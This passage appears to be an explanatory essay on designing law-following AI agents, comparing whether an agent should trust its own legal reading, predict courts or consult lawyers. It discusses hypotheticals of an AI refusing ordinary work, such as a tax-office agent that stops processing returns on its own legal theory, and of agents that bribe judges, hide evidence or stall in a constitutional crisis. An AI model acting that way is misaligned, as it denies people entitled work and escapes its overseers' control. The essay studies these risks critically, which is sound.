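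Both a high and a low threshold for refusal can do serious damage. According to Lawfare, an autonomous weapon with permissive rules would kill civilians unnecessarily, while one that was too cautious might refuse to fire at a lawful target and leave the soldiers who relied on it exposed. The law is also hard to apply. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, but states often regard the scope of direct participation as "undefined and largely undefinable". If a weapon referred every doubtful target to a commander, the answer might not come until after the battle.

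### Whether to trust its own reading

O'Keefe and colleagues ask how an agent should decide whether an action is legal. They warn that an agent that reads the statutes and precedents and acts on its own considered judgment could reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that its readiness to act on them might threaten the stability of the legal order. It might also find the law indeterminate, in which case careful reading would not produce an answer.

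Suppose an AI agent at a tax office studies the constitution and concludes that income tax is invalid, as some American tax protesters have argued for decades. It is certain of its reasoning, so it considers the case clear and stops processing returns. If certainty is the test, the agent must decide for itself in every case whether the law is clear. The designers could tell it to treat disagreement with nearly every court as a sign that it has gone wrong. That would probably keep it processing returns, but it would then be relying partly on what other people think.

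Good faith is also a problem. O'Keefe and colleagues want some way to distinguish an honest attempt to follow a reasonable interpretation from a rationalisation. Katz's experiments with judges suggest that readers may not be able to tell the difference from the written reasons. One method reported in Lawfare might help. It uses software to represent a legal argument as a graph, linking each premise to the conclusion it supports. A reviewer could then check the steps one at a time and find a missing one, but she could not learn from the graph whether "vehicle" covers a cargo bike.

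### Whether to predict a court

The agent could instead predict what a court would decide and act on that prediction. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more intuitively appealing because it ties the agent to an existing human authority. The approach resembles *acte clair*, under which a European judge must consider what other courts would find obvious.

Their main practical objection is that many rules that bind the executive branch will probably never reach a court. For example, American judges have often declined to rule on whether a president may send troops into a conflict without asking Congress. An agent in the defence department would have few rulings to learn from and perhaps no future ruling to predict. This is a problem for the proposal because its strongest case concerns government.

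The second objection is that an agent might correctly predict that it would get away with an action because it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or talk the president into a pardon. None of this would make the action legal. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the problem to the "Erie guess", in which an American federal judge who has to apply a state's law predicts how that state's highest court would rule. It would be improper for her to base this prediction on a swing judge's known weakness for bribes. They suggest restricting an agent's predictions in the same way.

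This restriction turns a forecast about real courts into a forecast about courts that behave properly, so somebody has to define proper behaviour. Bribes are easier to exclude than a judge's politics. In the data on Chevron, a panel's politics helped predict whether it would accept an agency's reading. An agent that knew which judges would hear a case could use this to predict better, but it might then call an action clearly lawful because of who was on the panel. If the designers forbid it to consider politics, which seems right, they are making a value judgment that an ideal of judging matters more than accuracy.

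Predicting how a court would rule leaves the agent less to judge for itself. Once the designers have chosen a court, decided which influences count and set a threshold, the agent only has to estimate a probability. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that a trial judge would allow an action and a 40% chance that the supreme court would, the designers' choice of court determines whether it acts. Lawfare adds that judges often intentionally leave parts of their reasoning out of their published opinions, so the evidence for these predictions is incomplete.

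Reliance on courts would also give individual judges more power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine that one district judge could change how every law-following agent reads a statute. Even an honest judge's mistake might then spread much further than usual. They suggest sending disputes about the law governing these agents to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. Agents in government may also have to heed the president, who can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. It is unsettled whether Congress could require agents to refuse such an interpretation. A soldier who doubts an order faces the same difficulty when the officer giving it assures him that it is lawful.

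### Whether to ask a lawyer

An agent could also ask for advice. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to be able to consult lawyers in hard cases. They think an agent probably should do so in some situations, but that having to ask every time would make it much less useful.

The critic's objection applies in full to this routing scheme. If the agent is confident that the income tax is invalid, it will not consult a lawyer. The designers can reduce the risk by listing matters on which it must always ask, such as the use of force or the search of a home. They must also choose the lawyers. A minister's own legal adviser may know the law best, but the wish to keep his job may bias his advice.

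O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, that military AI systems could stay out of a constitutional crisis if the law was truly ambiguous and leave it to the human military. The systems would then be referring an unclear case to humans when the stakes are highest. This could prevent them from deciding who governs, but it would reward anyone who could make the law look unclear. A president who had lost an election might need only a few lawyers willing to say that he had won. And if the AI systems already controlled the barracks gates, their refusal to act might help whichever side was inside.

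### Contested law as a design decision

All three methods leave open how the agent should interpret a rule. Lawfare asks whether a law-following agent should follow a law's words (textualism) or its purpose (purposivism), and how it should handle rules that divide benefits between groups, such as consumers and companies. It answers neither question, but concludes that law-following "requires explicit design decisions about legal interpretation and values". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* likewise lists the interpretive method among the choices designers must make, along with which country's law applies and how strong an assurance of compliance to demand.

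A textualist agent driving an ambulance would stop at the park gate, and a purposivist one would drive in. Every ambulance that used the system would follow whichever reading the designers chose or the training instilled. Lawfare points out that automatic compliance could also give force to rules that officials rarely enforce, even where legislators never meant anyone to apply them so strictly. In such a case, the agent's obedience may be unwelcome even if the law is clear.

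*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* answers the complaint that law is contested by pointing out that every instruction in ordinary language can be contested too, including the ones AI companies now write for their models. Legal systems at least have partial remedies, such as precedent and rules about who may change the rules. In one example, a user asks an AI system to unmask anonymous social media accounts, and the company has told the system only to "respect privacy". The system should look for similar cases and consider the instruction's purpose. This is better than guessing, although two lawyers following this advice could still disagree about which cases were similar.

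The survey takes a firmer position on some unjust laws, saying that a well-aligned system will clearly not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. It takes a much less definite position on a tax law that harms a minority too weak to change it, and it warns that systems which choose the laws they follow could erode the rule of law. This in effect extends the black flag test from orders to statutes. The agent would need to judge both what a law meant and whether it was unjust enough to disobey. The survey mentions international human rights as a possible standard, which would leave part of that judgment to the people who wrote the treaties.

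### Values in the reading itself

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that training an AI model and guiding a judge are versions of the same problem. A judge extrapolates from precedents, as a model does from its training data. When several extrapolations fit the past equally well, judges turn to justice or policy to choose between them, and AI designers add written principles. Caputo draws on Dworkin's view that a judge needs values to make sense of legal language, and compares it with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models against a list of principles.

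If Dworkin was right, an agent's considered reading of the law always involves values. So does its forecast of a court's ruling, because judges rely on their own values, though the agent need not share them. Caputo thinks designers should respond by using what legal theorists have learned about stating principles and applying them to new cases.

In one experiment he describes, researchers gave a model little more than an instruction to do what was good for humanity. It behaved quite well and detected harmful content better than a model trained on human ratings, but more specific principles let the researchers steer it better. They also warned that the model would interpret "good for humanity" based on its training data, in ways that are hard to discern before anyone uses the model. An agent told to refuse "clearly unlawful" orders would presumably interpret "clearly" in the same way.

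Caputo also describes an example-based approach. Researchers at the University of Washington, with whom he has since worked, took legal questions from an online forum and asked experts which facts would change the best response. A language model then varied those facts to produce new cases, and members of the public judged possible answers. When Caputo wrote, nobody had yet used such a collection to train a language model. The approach could suit a routing scheme, since an agent might act alone only when a request closely resembled decided cases that all had the same outcome. The park's agent would soon have plenty of pickups to compare. But the experts' list of relevant facts determines which cases count as similar, so if nobody had thought to include weight, the agent might treat a cargo bike as a bicycle.

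### Whether law is still clearer than morality

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that lawyers disagree a great deal about what the law is. They claim only that law is a better guide for AI agents than ethics. People broadly agree that law is found in constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions, while morality has no comparable list of sources. Legal rules also tend to be more explicit than ethical ones, and legal arguments are easier to check for validity. And when people disagree about a law, a court can settle the dispute authoritatively. Lawfare repeats these points but admits that legislators often draft vaguely.

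The comparison is convincing for a speed limit, which gives a driver much more specific guidance than an instruction to be considerate. It is weaker for the constitutional rules that government agents would most need to follow. The US Constitution forbids "unreasonable" searches and "cruel and unusual" punishments, and those words are hardly more precise than ordinary moral ones.

Courts can still make such words clearer over time. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's past movements from a phone company. Before that ruling, an agent ordered to get these records without a warrant would have had to decide for itself whether the search was reasonable. Afterwards, it could refuse the order without weighing privacy against law enforcement, because five judges had already done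 so. The Court expressly left open whether police need a warrant for a list of every phone that connected to a particular cell tower, so the agent would still have had to ask someone about that.
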